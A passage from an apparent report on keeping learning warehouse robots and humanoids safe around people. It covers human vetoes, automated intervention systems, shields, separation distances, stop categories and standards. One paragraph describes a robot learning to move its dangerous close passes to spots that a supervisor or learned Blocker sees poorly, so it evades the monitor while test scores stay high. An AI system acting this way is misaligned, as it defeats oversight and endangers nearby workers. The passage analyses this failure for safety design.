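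The labelling was quick because the program initially attempted a catastrophe about once in 166 observations, so examples accumulated quickly. Once it had learned to avoid catastrophes, ρ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with a program at that level, the labelling would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, which is about 110 days without a break, or 333 eight-hour shifts.

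The better a robot behaves, the longer a person has to wait for the examples of dangerous behavior needed to train an automated watcher. Many robots now start from a pretrained model and may rarely do anything dangerous in the first hours. This is good for the people nearby, but it makes collecting examples slow from the beginning.

Vetoes can cause the same problem by themselves. In Space Invaders, the program began each game on the left. After the person blocked it a few times from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it received no penalties. It never went under the other two barriers, so the person got no examples of it shooting them. Saunders and colleagues estimated that waiting for such examples would have taken 70 hours. They solved the problem by starting some games with the program in the centre or on the right.

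The equivalent for the box collector would be to stage encounters in a closed cell. If technicians can set up a padded dummy in a new position every two minutes, collecting 120 examples takes four hours, however careful the robot is. Because these examples would train the Blocker on dummies in a cell, engineers would have to test whether it also recognises people between racks.

Handing over to the Blocker still saved a lot of labour. Saunders and colleagues report that a person labelled about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders in four hours, and that supervising the whole run of 5 million frames would have taken 125 hours. At that rate the full run would take 500 hours, but the program chose an action only every fourth frame, which may explain the difference. Supervising other games would take longer. In Montezuma's Revenge, a program might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a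 ledge it could fall from, and watching those frames would take at least a year.

One way to lower N is to collect more useful examples. In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) first trained a network to predict the result of each action. A controller used these predictions to choose actions, while a person vetoed the unsafe ones. They tested this in a small grid world where the catastrophe was stepping into water. A blocker trained on 1,000 labelled steps from this controller caught every unsafe action in a separate test, while one trained on 1,000 steps from an ordinary learner caught 96 per cent. During training, the full system had 22 catastrophes, compared with 157 for the ordinary learner with a blocker.

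However, those 22 catastrophes happened even though the blocker had a perfect detection rate on the test set, which contained only situations already collected. Prakash and colleagues note that it is very difficult to train a blocker for every possible state, especially states the learner has never encountered.

### Calling a person when the robot needs one

Handing all of the watching to a machine may be the wrong aim. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders says that if a robot meets some situations only late in training, either a person has to watch the whole time or the system has to detect new situations and bring the person back. Saunders and colleagues had set a strict standard for the second option, under which the system must block the action or make sure a person is watching whenever a new kind of catastrophe is possible. Where the task allows a delay, the system could block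 every unfamiliar action until a person has judged it, so nobody would have to react within a second.

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) built *ThriftyDAgger*, a system that decides when to call a person, though they designed it to save the person's time. It runs two tests at every step.

The first is for novelty. The system trains several networks on different samples of the same human data and measures how much their proposed actions vary. A high variance suggests the human data contained nothing similar to the current situation. For example, if five networks for the box collector propose steering angles of 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 degrees in an ordinary aisle, the variance is 0.4. In front of an unfamiliar machine, they might propose −30, 0, 5, 25 and 40 degrees, with a variance of 566.

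The second test is for risk, which *ThriftyDAgger* defines as

Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

where Q is the estimated probability that the robot will complete its task after taking action a in state s, discounted for the time it takes. This test catches familiar but difficult moments, such as when the robot has to thread a ring over a peg.

The person chooses a budget, such as 1 per cent of all steps, and the system sets each threshold so that only the top 1 per cent of past scores exceed it. After a takeover, the robot gets control back only when its proposed action is close to the person's and its risk is below the median of past states. This stricter rule for returning control prevents it from switching back and forth.

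In a simulated ring-threading task, the policy trained with *ThriftyDAgger* succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts without help, and in 49 when trained without either the novelty or the risk test. A policy trained with HG-DAgger, in which the person decides when to take over, succeeded in 57. The person took over less often with *ThriftyDAgger* than with HG-DAgger, but for longer each time, and so steered for about twice as many steps per attempt.

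Ten people then looked after three simulated robots while playing a memory game with cards. With *ThriftyDAgger*, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average, compared with 5.1 when people had to watch all three robots and decide for themselves when to step in. In the second case, they did not play the game at all. This is good evidence that a robot that asks for help uses a person's time better than one that needs constant watching.

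This would not necessarily make people safer. The box collector can deliver in 14 steps by passing close behind a picker, or in 20 steps by a longer, safer route. With a discount factor of 0.95 and certain success, Q is 0.95¹⁴, or 0.49, for the short route and 0.95²⁰, or 0.36, for the long one. The risk score, 1 − Q, is therefore 0.51 for the short route and 0.64 for the long one, so the system would be more likely to call a person when the robot chooses the safer route.

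The budget is also a poor fit for safety because it bases the number of calls on how much time people have. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues suggest lowering it at night, when fewer operators may be available. That makes sense for robots that get stuck, but a picker needs as much protection at night as during the day.

### Sharing a few people among many robots

With a large fleet, the system also has to decide which robot gets help first. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives each robot a priority score at every step and sends each free person to the robot with the highest score. A person who has started helping stays for a minimum time. Robots with a score of zero get no help even if somebody is free.

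Their main method ranks robots in three groups:

1. Robots that can't continue without a physical reset, for example because they have fallen over.
2. Robots whose networks disagree about what to do.
3. Robots that are likely to end up needing a reset soon, according to a network trained on past failures.

For an initial period, the method ignores the first group, because a poor policy would soon fail again and people can teach it more by steering other robots. Hoque, Chen and colleagues judge the result by the return on human effort:

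return = (M/N) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

In simulation, ten supervisors looked after 100 robots that were learning to walk on two legs, walk on four, or turn a cube in a robot hand. The method achieved a return up to 8.8 times that of the alternatives. With four real robot arms pushing blocks and two people helping over the internet, it still did best, but only by a small margin.

The supervisors in the simulations were programs, and the model assumes that people understand each robot's situation perfectly, switch between robots instantly and have no network delay. These assumptions matter little for a robot lying on its side, because it can wait. Suppose each of 100 robots needs help 5 per cent of the time, independently. More than ten will need help at once about 1.1 per cent of the time, or 41 seconds in an hour. That is excellent service for stuck robots, but if the robots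 needed help because they were about to hit someone, several people could be injured in those 41 seconds.

The order of the groups would also be dangerous in a warehouse, because a robot that has already fallen comes before one that is heading for trouble. The constraints cover only falls, dropped cubes and blocks pushed out of reach, so a robot that knocks a picker down and drives on has not violated any of them. Hoque, Chen and colleagues mention that a fleet in a safety-critical setting could aim to minimise violations instead. A company that did so would have to define violations in terms of people and put imminent danger first.

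### Correcting the robot without a person

Three systems from 2026 automate the correction as well as the decision to intervene. All three build on the methods behind HIL-SERL, in which a person corrects a robot arm while it learns.

Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, trained a network to estimate how far an attempt has progressed, from 0 at the start to 1 at success. Their system intervenes when progress stalls. It computes

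R = (1 − V) × Σ 0.9ⁱ × (0.005 − ΔVᵢ)

V is the current progress estimate and ΔVᵢ is its change i steps ago. The sum covers the last eight steps, with less weight on older ones. A second network learns to predict R, and the system takes over when the prediction reaches zero. If V has been stuck at 0.5 for eight steps, R is 0.5 × 5.7 × 0.005, or about 0.014, and the system intervenes. If V has been rising by 0.02 a step, R is about −0.043, and the policy keeps control.

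To correct the robot, the system searches a memory of past attempts for a similar difficulty. It retrieves a more promising state that the robot reached later in that attempt, and a separate policy steers the robot towards it. The group tested this on a robot arm with five tasks: picking out an eggplant, inserting a tube, inserting a memory module, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel. The share of training steps under human control fell from 34.3 per cent with HIL-SERL to 14.6 per cent, a reduction of 57 per cent. Average success rose from 81 to 88 per cent, which the paper reports as a relative improvement of 8.6 per cent. The success rates come from 20 attempts per task, so a difference of seven successes in 100 could easily be due to chance.

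AutoSERL, the system in Liu, Yu and colleagues' paper, replaces the person with geometric rules based on one recorded demonstration. If the robot's hand strays more than 2 centimetres from a moving section of the recorded path, the system steers it back to within half a centimetre, unless that would mean going backwards. If the hand is near the object and makes almost no progress along the path for 20 steps, the system moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. When the robot completes an attempt with fewer than ten interventions, all the help stops for good.

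On six tasks, including inserting plugs, hanging up objects and opening a drawer, the finished policies succeeded in all 50 test attempts. AutoSERL needed no more training time than HIL-SERL on five of the six. It learned to hang up a spoon in 35 minutes instead of 70. The exception was inserting a USB plug, which took 8 minutes to learn instead of 6. A person still had to record the demonstration, choose the recovery points and label the successes by hand.

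On the drawer task, when the help continued throughout training, performance peaked and then declined because the policy came to rely on it. The rule that switches off the help therefore makes sense for teaching, but a guard should stay while the robot is still learning, because the robot can forget a danger, as the Pong experiment showed.

The newest system, *UniIntervene++*, learns which of three controllers should control the robot at any moment. One is the policy itself. Another steers the hand back towards a demonstrated path, and the third, called CodePolicy, runs a programmed sequence of movements using the estimated positions of objects. A scheduler learns the value of each choice from the task reward, minus a penalty for using help. A scheduler that always chose reliable help would give the policy no practice, so the system regularly makes the policy work alone for a while. These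 periods get longer if the policy makes enough progress without straying too far.

Across five tasks on a real robot arm, the method had the highest success rate and almost eliminated human steering. The table shows the averages as percentages.

| Method | Success | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67 | 54.03 |
| AutoSERL | 73.67 | 14.29 |
| *UniIntervene* | 83.67 | 18.84 |
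| *UniIntervene++* | 89.67 | 0.77 |

The two older systems did less well here than in their own papers. AutoSERL needed human help, and *UniIntervene* succeeded no more often than HIL-SERL, although the same university group had developed it. Two of the five tasks were new, and in one AutoSERL closed the gripper without catching a ring, then continued along the recorded path with the gripper empty.

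Automated help controlled the robots for about 55 per cent of the training steps, so they were far from learning alone. Without CodePolicy, the success rate on the two tasks tested was zero. Some of the human work had therefore moved from steering the robots to programming the automated help.

*UniIntervene++* also keeps a person as a safety backstop outside the scheduler, mainly for early training. On the ring task, people controlled the robot for 0.3 per cent of the steps, or about 24 seconds of the 131-minute training. But the person had to be ready throughout, and people find it especially hard to keep watch well when they have so little to do.

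### Danger to people, or a lack of progress?

None of these systems was designed to protect a bystander. Deng and colleagues explicitly target attempts that are "not unsafe yet fail to progress". The table compares what sets off each system with a danger it might miss in a warehouse.

| System | What sets it off | What it might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues' Blocker | An action like those a person vetoed | A danger unlike the labelled examples |
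| *ThriftyDAgger* | Disagreement between networks, or a low chance of success | A familiar shortcut close behind a picker |
| *Fleet-DAgger* | A robot that is disabled, uncertain or likely to be disabled | A collision that leaves the robot able to work |
| *UniIntervene* | Several steps with little progress | A quick, successful delivery that endangers someone |
| AutoSERL | Distance from a recorded path, or no movement along it | A person standing on the path |
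| *UniIntervene++* | A higher learned value for one of the helpers | Contact that does not affect the task reward |

Some automated monitors react in ways that are sensible in a tabletop experiment with nobody in reach, but that could make a dangerous situation worse. Suppose the box collector has stopped correctly in front of a kneeling picker. After eight steps without progress, a monitor like the one in *UniIntervene* would take over and try to get it moving. AutoSERL's rules would steer an arm that had moved aside for someone back towards the recorded path.

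Training a watcher on human interventions does not automatically solve this, because what it learns depends on why people intervened. In the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, supervisors mostly stepped in when progress stalled, so a program that copied them would learn to detect stalling. Their corrections were also unreliable. The researchers estimated that the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 per cent of cases. The Blocker learned about danger because the researchers who did the watching vetoed only catastrophic actions.

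Recent failure monitors have the same limitation. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) looks inside a vision-language-action model for patterns that precede a failed attempt. With one model, the monitor scored 0.991 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation of failures from successes and 0.5 means guessing. But an attempt counts as a failure only if the robot never reaches the last stage of its task, so an arm that hit someone's hand and still put the bowl on the plate would count as a success. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a detector for erratic behaviour and stalled tasks. It does not try to predict failures but finds them as they happen, which is too late when the failure is a collision.

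Two other projects come closer to watching for danger. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) tested whether general-purpose models that interpret images can judge a robot's safety. The models could warn of unsafe events in advance, but the study used recorded data and left rare unsafe situations and links to conventional safety mechanisms for later work.

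*WAtcher* (2026) predicts whether a robot's next commands will cause a collision within about a second. It counts unintended contact as a hazard but not failure at the task, which is the right distinction for protecting people. In a test with 100 hazardous and 200 safe cases, its monitor missed 5 of the hazards and wrongly flagged 6 of the safe cases. The hazards were collisions with objects, the surroundings or the robot itself, so the test does not show how well the monitor would recognise a person about to step into the robot's path.

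### What one missed detection costs

A monitor that catches nine stalled attempts in ten is very useful, because each one it misses only wastes a minute of the robot's time and means somebody has to reset it. But if it misses a robot driving at a picker, the picker may end up with a broken leg. If a robot makes 50 dangerous movements a week and its monitor misses 5 per cent of them, as *WAtcher*'s did in the test, the monitor will miss two or three every week.

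Lowering the threshold would catch more unsafe cases, but false alarms are already a problem. *WAtcher*'s monitor flagged 3 per cent of the safe cases. At that rate in ordinary driving, a robot making two decisions a second would stop needlessly 216 times an hour. Staff would soon want to raise the threshold or turn the monitor off.

Proving that a monitor misses very few dangers is also hard. If it misses a fraction m of all dangers, its chance of catching all n dangers in a test is (1 − m)ⁿ. A monitor that misses one danger in 40 would catch all 120 dangers in a test about 5 per cent of the time. To rule out a miss rate of one in 1,000 with the same confidence, engineers need about 3,000 dangerous cases. With a careful robot and the labelling speed from Pong, a person would have to watch for 0.8 × 100,000 × 3,000 seconds, or more than seven years, to collect them, so engineers would have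 to stage nearly all of them.

A Blocker that does well on a test may not keep doing well, because the robot learns from what the Blocker lets through. A robot that loses reward when a supervisor intervenes can move its close passes to places the supervisor sees poorly, and it can exploit a Blocker's blind spots in the same way. If a Blocker stops 99 of every 100 close passes and misses only those in one badly lit aisle, the robot can learn to make all its close passes in that aisle. The Blocker would then miss every one, although it would still score 99 per cent on the original test.

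## What protects people when the supervisor misses a mistake?

Supervisors lose concentration, and automated monitors miss some of the dangers they are meant to detect. A robot that works among people therefore needs protection that depends on neither. In the usual design, the learned policy selects a movement, and a separate safety-rated function can slow or stop the robot whatever the policy selects. If the box collector's policy selects "forward" while a picker kneels in the aisle, a laser scanner detects something in the robot's path, without having to recognise it as a person, and a safety controller applies the brakes.

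This design also limits what engineers have to prove. Nobody can test everything a neural network might do, especially if it changes every night. The scanner, the controller and the brakes stay the same, so engineers can test them once and rely on the results until somebody alters them. Engineers rate the safety function these parts perform by its performance level, from a to e in the standard ISO 13849-1. At level d, the function fails dangerously less than once per million hours on average. A fleet of 100 robots that each work 6,000 hours a year would therefore average less than one dangerous failure a year, and a failure injures someone only if a person is in the way at the time.

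The rating covers faults in the protective equipment but not dangers its designers overlooked. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* describes a 2018 accident in which a robot at a New Jersey fulfilment centre punctured a can of bear repellent. More than 50 workers needed treatment on site, and 24 went to hospital. The robot was working as designed, but its safety system did not account for what the robot was carrying.

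### How far away a robot has to stop

Speed and separation monitoring is a protective method that keeps the robot far enough from people to stop before it reaches them. ISO/TS 15066, the specification that also contains the contact-force limits described earlier, gives the minimum distance as

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Suppose the box collector is moving at 1.5 metres a second and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared, so it takes one second to stop. Its scanner and controller take 0.1 seconds to react. If the system does not measure people's speed, engineers normally assume they walk at 1.6 metres a second.

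| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | Distance the person walks before the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 1.0) = 1.76 m |
| S_r | Distance the robot travels before its brakes act | 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 m |
| S_s | Braking distance | 1.5² / (2 × 1.5) = 0.75 m |
| C | How far a body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it | 0.85 m |
| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | 0.10 m |
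| Z_r | Error in the robot's own position | 0.05 m |
| S | Minimum distance | 3.66 m |

The term C matters because a scanner at ankle height, for example, detects legs but not an outstretched arm. The distance the person walks is the largest term, at nearly half the total. A human supervisor is a poor substitute for this function because a reaction time of one second, instead of 0.1, raises the minimum distance to 6.45 metres.

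When someone comes within 3.66 metres, the controller can lower the robot's permitted speed as the gap shrinks instead of stopping it completely. The box collector could still move at about 0.6 metres a second with a person two metres away, and at 0.25 metres a second with a person 1.47 metres away. If the gap were less than about 1.16 metres, it could not move at all, because even a very slow robot has to allow for the person's reach, measurement errors and a step taken during the reaction time. In a narrow aisle, it would have to wait until the picker moved away.

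The formula can protect only people the sensors detect. At the blind corner described earlier, the robot and the picker are about 2.1 metres apart when they first come into each other's view. To keep the minimum distance from that moment, the robot must already be moving at less than 0.7 metres a second. Engineers must therefore set a lower speed near such corners in advance or mount sensors that cover both aisles. NVIDIA (2026), which makes computer chips for robots, has announced software that uses external cameras and AI agents to extend a robot's view and control its behaviour.

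### Shields that check each action

A protective stop interrupts the task without providing a better action. A shield is a program between the policy and the motors that lets only safe actions through. It can replace an unsafe action with a safe one, change it to the nearest safe action, or remove unsafe actions before the policy chooses. When a picker is kneeling in front of the robot, for example, the shield might remove "forward" and let the policy choose the best of the other four actions. The Blocker that learned from a person's vetoes was a shield based on examples. Other shields calculate which actions are safe, using a model of how the robot and the people can move.

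A shield of this second type should allow an action only if the robot can still stop safely after it. Suppose the box collector is 1.4 metres from a standing picker and moving towards them at 1.5 metres a second. Moving forward for another half-second would not hit the picker, but it would leave a gap of 65 centimetres, and the robot needs 75 to stop. The shield should therefore block that action.

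Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, built such a shield for a robot arm with six joints that learned to reach target positions while a person worked at the same table. The policy chose new joint positions at least five times a second, and the shield checked the movement 250 times a second. Each check had three parts:

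1. The shield calculated all the space that the person's body might occupy by the time the arm could stop, assuming that no joint moved faster than 2 metres a second.
2. It calculated all the space that the arm would sweep through during the next step and the stop after it. It enclosed the person and the arm in capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends, because a computer can test these for overlap quickly.
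3. If the capsules didn't overlap, the arm took the step. If they did, it carried out the stopping movement that the shield had approved in the previous check.

The arm starts at rest, which Thumm and Althoff count as safe, and takes a step only if it will still be able to stop safely afterwards. The guarantee therefore holds for as long as the robot runs. It doesn't depend on the policy, which may be untrained, exploring or changing.

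Hard braking keeps the restricted space small. Each joint slowed down at no more than 2 radians per second squared in normal movement, but at up to 10 in a protective stop. From the top speed of 2 radians per second, a joint would take about one second to stop at the gentle rate and about 0.2 seconds at the hard one. A person's hand moving at 2 metres per second would travel 2 metres during the gentle stop and 40 centimetres during the hard one. With gentle braking alone, the arm would have had to stop whenever someone was almost anywhere near the table.

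### What happened when the arm learned with a shield

Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation, using a motion-capture recording of a person who walked up to a table and turned a wrench. In one experiment, the arm had to reach random targets. Without the shield, it hit the person dangerously in about 20 per cent of attempts, which would be about 1,200 collisions in a training run of 6,000 attempts. With the shield, there were no dangerous collisions.

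The shield had little effect on task performance. Both versions ended training with a success rate of about 65 per cent, although the unshielded one learned slightly faster. In another 10 per cent of attempts, the simulated person walked into the arm after it had stopped. Such contact is possible because the shield guarantees only that the arm will not be moving when it happens. The remaining 25 per cent ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the way to the target.

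In a second experiment, the person stood in the shortest path to the target. The shielded arm learned to go around the person. The unshielded arm collided in almost every attempt during the first half of training and in about a quarter of attempts later, and it never learned to reach the target. It may have failed partly because each collision ended the attempt, so it rarely got far enough to discover a longer route. Thumm and Althoff also tried giving the unshielded arm a large penalty for collisions, but this did not improve its training.

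The way the arm recorded its experience probably helped too. The replay buffer stored the policy's own choice and the result, even if the shield had stopped the arm, so a choice that led towards the person was recorded as making no progress. When a supervisor will eventually leave, the advice is instead to record the substituted action. With a permanent shield, the robot has to learn what its commands will do with the shield in place. But a policy trained this way may never learn to avoid people by itself, so the shield should stay even if the robot seems to have become careful.

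The experiment had no physical robot, and every attempt used the same recording with small changes in position and timing. The person never flinched, changed course or reached for the arm. These limits matter more for the success rates than for the guarantee, which allows for any human movement below the assumed speed. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) addresses how often the protective layer has to intervene, which remains a practical problem.

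### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function slows the robot gradually as it approaches a limit. Engineers define a function h that measures the remaining safety margin. It is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. Every command then has to satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

The left side is the rate at which the margin h changes, and α is a positive constant that engineers choose. The margin can shrink no faster than α times its current value. This maximum rate approaches zero as h does, so a robot that starts with a positive margin never crosses the limit. A filter applies the rule by choosing the command closest to the policy's that satisfies the inequality.

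Suppose the box collector must stay at least 0.5 metres from a standing picker. The margin is then h = d − 0.5, where d is the distance between them in metres. If the robot drives towards the picker at speed v, the margin shrinks at v, and the rule becomes v ≤ α·(d − 0.5). With α set to 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 1.5 metres per second from two metres away and up to 0.5 from one metre away, but it may not move any closer at half a metre. The filter changes the policy's speed only when it exceeds the limit.

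A picker walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second also shrinks the margin at that rate. At two metres, the robot's highest permitted speed is then 1.5 − 1.6 = −0.1 metres a second, so it has to back away at 0.1 metres a second or faster. If a rack blocks its retreat, no command satisfies the inequality and the guarantee no longer holds.

Engineers have to choose an α that suits the robot's brakes. If they set α to 3 for the standing picker, the rule allows the robot to keep moving at 1.5 metres a second until it is one metre away. It then needs 75 centimetres to stop and ends up 25 centimetres from the picker, half the required gap. Engineers can avoid this by including the braking distance in h.

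Thumm and Althoff raise two objections to an earlier method that also changed an unsafe action to the nearest safe one. The method is correct only if the computer finds an exact solution in time, and engineers struggle to express complex, unknown human movement as constraints. Both problems can also affect barrier functions, which are easier to use for a vehicle that only has to keep its distance than for an arm working around somebody's hands.

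### Exploring within a constraint

Another approach builds the limit into the learning. In constrained reinforcement learning, the robot receives a cost as well as a reward, and the algorithm looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ·rₜ ] subject to E[ Σ cₜ ] ≤ D

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, cₜ is the cost, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and D is the highest average cost per trip that the designers will accept. A common method multiplies the cost by a weight and subtracts the result from the reward. The algorithm raises the weight when the average cost is above D and lowers it when the average is below D, so designers don't have to guess the right weight.

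The limit applies to an average, so it can allow behaviour that no supervisor would accept. The box collector gains 1.3 points by taking the short route behind a picker, and that route leads to a collision once in a thousand trips. Suppose the designers allow one collision in 10,000 trips and the longer route causes none. The best policy within the limit takes the short route on one trip in ten. A robot that makes 500 trips a day could hit someone every 20 days on average without exceeding its limit.

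The algorithm also has to encounter unsafe events before it can predict them. Designers can reduce the harm by counting close passes as unsafe events too. Thumm and Althoff note that some constrained methods have very few violations, but that none can guarantee safety at all times. Constrained learning could therefore reduce how often a robot relies on its shield, but it does not replace the shield.

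### What each guarantee assumes

The table compares the assumptions behind each method and its effect on the robot's work.

| Method | Sensing | Human speed | Braking | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and separation monitoring | Detects everyone within the minimum distance | Usually at most 1.6 m/s | Known worst-case stopping distance | Robot slows or waits near people |
| Thumm and Althoff's shield | Locates every human joint within a known error | No joint faster than 2 m/s | Arm follows its planned stop exactly | Similar success in one test, better in another |
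| Barrier function | Measures the margin continuously | Known limit on how fast people approach | Strong enough for the chosen α | Robot slows early and may have to back away |
| Constrained learning | Records collisions or close passes | Similar to that in training | Similar to that in training | Robot may take longer routes, and no single trip is guaranteed safe |

A guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. The minimum distance assumes that a picker covers 1.76 metres in the 1.1 seconds the box collector takes to react and stop. A picker running at 4 metres a second covers 4.4 metres in that time, so the minimum distance is 2.64 metres too short. If a dusty floor reduces braking from 1.5 to 1 metre per second squared, the robot needs almost 1.2 metres more. Engineers have to measure the stopping distance with the heaviest load on the worst floor, and they may need separate rules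 for aisles with forklifts, which can approach much faster than a person on foot.

Sensing is the most difficult assumption to satisfy. In a laboratory, a motion-capture system can track every joint of a person's body, but in a warehouse, racks and pallets block its view. Thumm and Althoff note that their method also works with simpler sensors such as light curtains, which detect anyone crossing a row of beams. These sensors give less information about where the person is, so the robot has to keep a larger distance.

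The first three methods can remain valid for a robot that learns. Engineers can limit the robot's speed and load in the safety controller, so the policy can't exceed the values used in the calculations, however much it changes.

### When stopping is dangerous

All these protective functions depend on a stopped robot being safe. A wheeled vehicle usually is, although it may stop across an exit or in the path of a forklift. This is less certain for an arm carrying a box. A suction gripper may drop its load if it loses power, so engineers need to maintain the vacuum or add a mechanical clamp.

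The international standard IEC 60204-1 defines three kinds of stop. Category 0 cuts the power immediately. Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine slows to a stop, then cuts it. Category 2 also brings the machine to a controlled stop but leaves the power on. A humanoid balances with its motors, so a category 0 stop can make it fall. A category 1 stop is safe only if the robot has reached a stable position before the power goes off.

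Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company changed the safety system of Digit, its humanoid for factories and warehouses. An early version had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added an external safety controller, but Digit fell if it lost communication with the controller, and this created a new danger. The company later put a safety controller inside the robot and added a category 1 stop, so that Digit could stop under control if communication failed. These changes still could not guarantee the safety of people nearby, and customers' robots worked inside physical barriers.

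An engineer also needs to know whether an emergency stop would succeed when somebody presses the button. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) treats this as a probability. When a stop begins, a fixed fallback controller tries to bring the robot into a stable posture without a fall. A neural network, which serves as the monitor, learns to predict from the robot's current state whether this would work. For example, a humanoid might be almost certain to stop safely when standing upright with no load, but less certain to do so when turning quickly with a heavy box. The researchers demonstrated the monitor on a Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid.

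This kind of monitor could keep the robot out of states from which it cannot stop safely. But the protection would then depend partly on a learned network, which could be wrong about states unlike those in its training data. The researchers define the chance of a safe stop as depending on the robot's policy, so engineers would probably have to retest the monitor after each policy update.

Certification has a similar gap. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) divides protection into detecting a danger, evaluating it and reacting to it. Existing standards apply directly to detection and evaluation but only partly to the reaction, because no machinery standard governs how a legged robot stops. In the study's system, an emergency stop commands the robot to stand still with its motors on. The researchers tentatively compare this to a category 1 stop but do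 not classify it definitively without tests of the robot's internal behaviour. An inspector could therefore certify the equipment that sends the stop command without knowing whether the robot would stay upright.

### Digit 5

Agility unveiled its fifth-generation humanoid, Digit 5, on 15 September 2026. The robot is 1.81 metres tall, weighs 129 kilograms and can lift 23 kilograms, according to Fokin's *Андроид Agility Robotics присел при опасном сближении с людьми* (2026). The first customers should get access in the first half of 2027. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), the robot uses AI algorithms and new sensors to detect people nearby, then stops or sits if necessary to avoid a collision. It also gives visible and audible warnings before it moves. In a company video described in Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid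 Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026), it drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

Sitting makes sense as a response because it reduces the energy that a later fall could release. If the centre of mass of the 129-kilogram Digit 5 is 0.9 metres above the floor when it stands, a fall can release about 1,140 joules. If sitting lowers it to 0.4 metres, the figure is about 510. However, the robot still has to sit down without falling, and it needs enough warning to do so. Once seated, it is also a large obstacle in an aisle that people may need to leave quickly.

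Customers have a strong reason to want robots that can work without barriers. Claims Journal quotes Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, as saying that nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs a 10-by-20-foot plexiglass enclosure. But the same article notes that humanoids with legs are less predictable near people, and a bigger safety risk, than similar robots with wheels.

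The public evidence for Digit 5's safety is still thin. The table separates the main claims from the evidence behind them.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The robot detects people and avoids them, stops or sits | The company's description and a promotional video |
| It can work near people without barriers | A design goal for a robot that ships in 2027 |
| Its safety software will meet recognised standards | NVIDIA's June 2026 announcement, which placed final third-party certification in the future |
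| Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours | The company's figure, from a period when its robots worked behind barriers |

NVIDIA supplies the computer on which Digit 5 detects people. NVIDIA's announcement says that it and Digit's maker will use an NVIDIA laboratory to check Digit's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity before the final certification. TÜV Rheinland, an independent inspection company, was also assessing whether NVIDIA's robot computer and software were ready for certification. Another inspection company, TÜV SÜD, had inspected the chip and core software under ISO 26262, a standard for road vehicles. None of these checks certifies the whole robot, and a reliable computer can still run a network that fails to detect a kneeling picker. The September reports by Fokin, Claims Journal and Tangermann mention no certificate for Digit 5.

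Agility is developing protections beyond the robot's own systems. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reports that the company is working with FORT Robotics on a portable device that lets a person stop a Digit immediately, and on systems that extend the robot's awareness beyond its own sensors. Digit 5 also provides little evidence about robots learning around people. NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* describes Agility developing the controller for Digit's movements in simulation, so the robot does not have to learn them by trial and error in a warehouse.

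### The standards for robots and driverless trucks

The safety standard that applies to a robot depends on how it moves. Part 1 of ISO 10218:2025 covers industrial robots, and Part 2 covers their installation. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, including many of the vehicles that carry goods around warehouses. According to a proposal published by BSI, the British standards organisation, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 3691-4 excludes robots that have to balance actively. A wheeled truck with an arm may therefore need both standards, while neither covers the risks of a humanoid that has to balance actively as it moves around.

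Experts are writing ISO 25785-1 to fill that gap. It covers industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability, whether they use legs, wheels or something else. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft, so the text could still change. ISO also has a working draft for other industrial mobile robots, except trucks, which ISO 3691-4 covers. Tech Briefs quotes Melonee Wise, who worked at Agility, as saying that humanoids are harder to cover because they are useful for touching and handling things, while mobile robots stay safe mainly by avoiding contact.

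ISO 10218 and ISO 3691-4 are poorly suited to behaviour that changes after approval. Under both, engineers assess a defined use of the machine, check that its protective functions work, and reassess it after a significant change. Neither standard sets out how to approve a policy that keeps learning. A company can still apply them to a robot with such a policy if the protective functions stay fixed and every new policy keeps the robot within the speeds, loads and areas the engineers assessed. If an update sends the robot into a new area, the company has to decide whether the old assessment still applies.

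Both standards provide for human intervention through emergency stops and manual operation. An attentive supervisor doesn't replace the protective functions that the standards require. EHS Today reports that the second part of the US standard R15.08 also requires companies that use the robots to assess the risks of each site before installation, including floor conditions, overhead obstructions and tight passages.

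### The EU Machinery Regulation

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but the European Union's Machinery Regulation, number 2023/1230, is binding. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the older Machinery Directive. It refers explicitly to machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which would include a robot that continues to learn in service. Its main requirements for such machines are:

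- The manufacturer's risk assessment has to include hazards that will foreseeably arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in the intended way.
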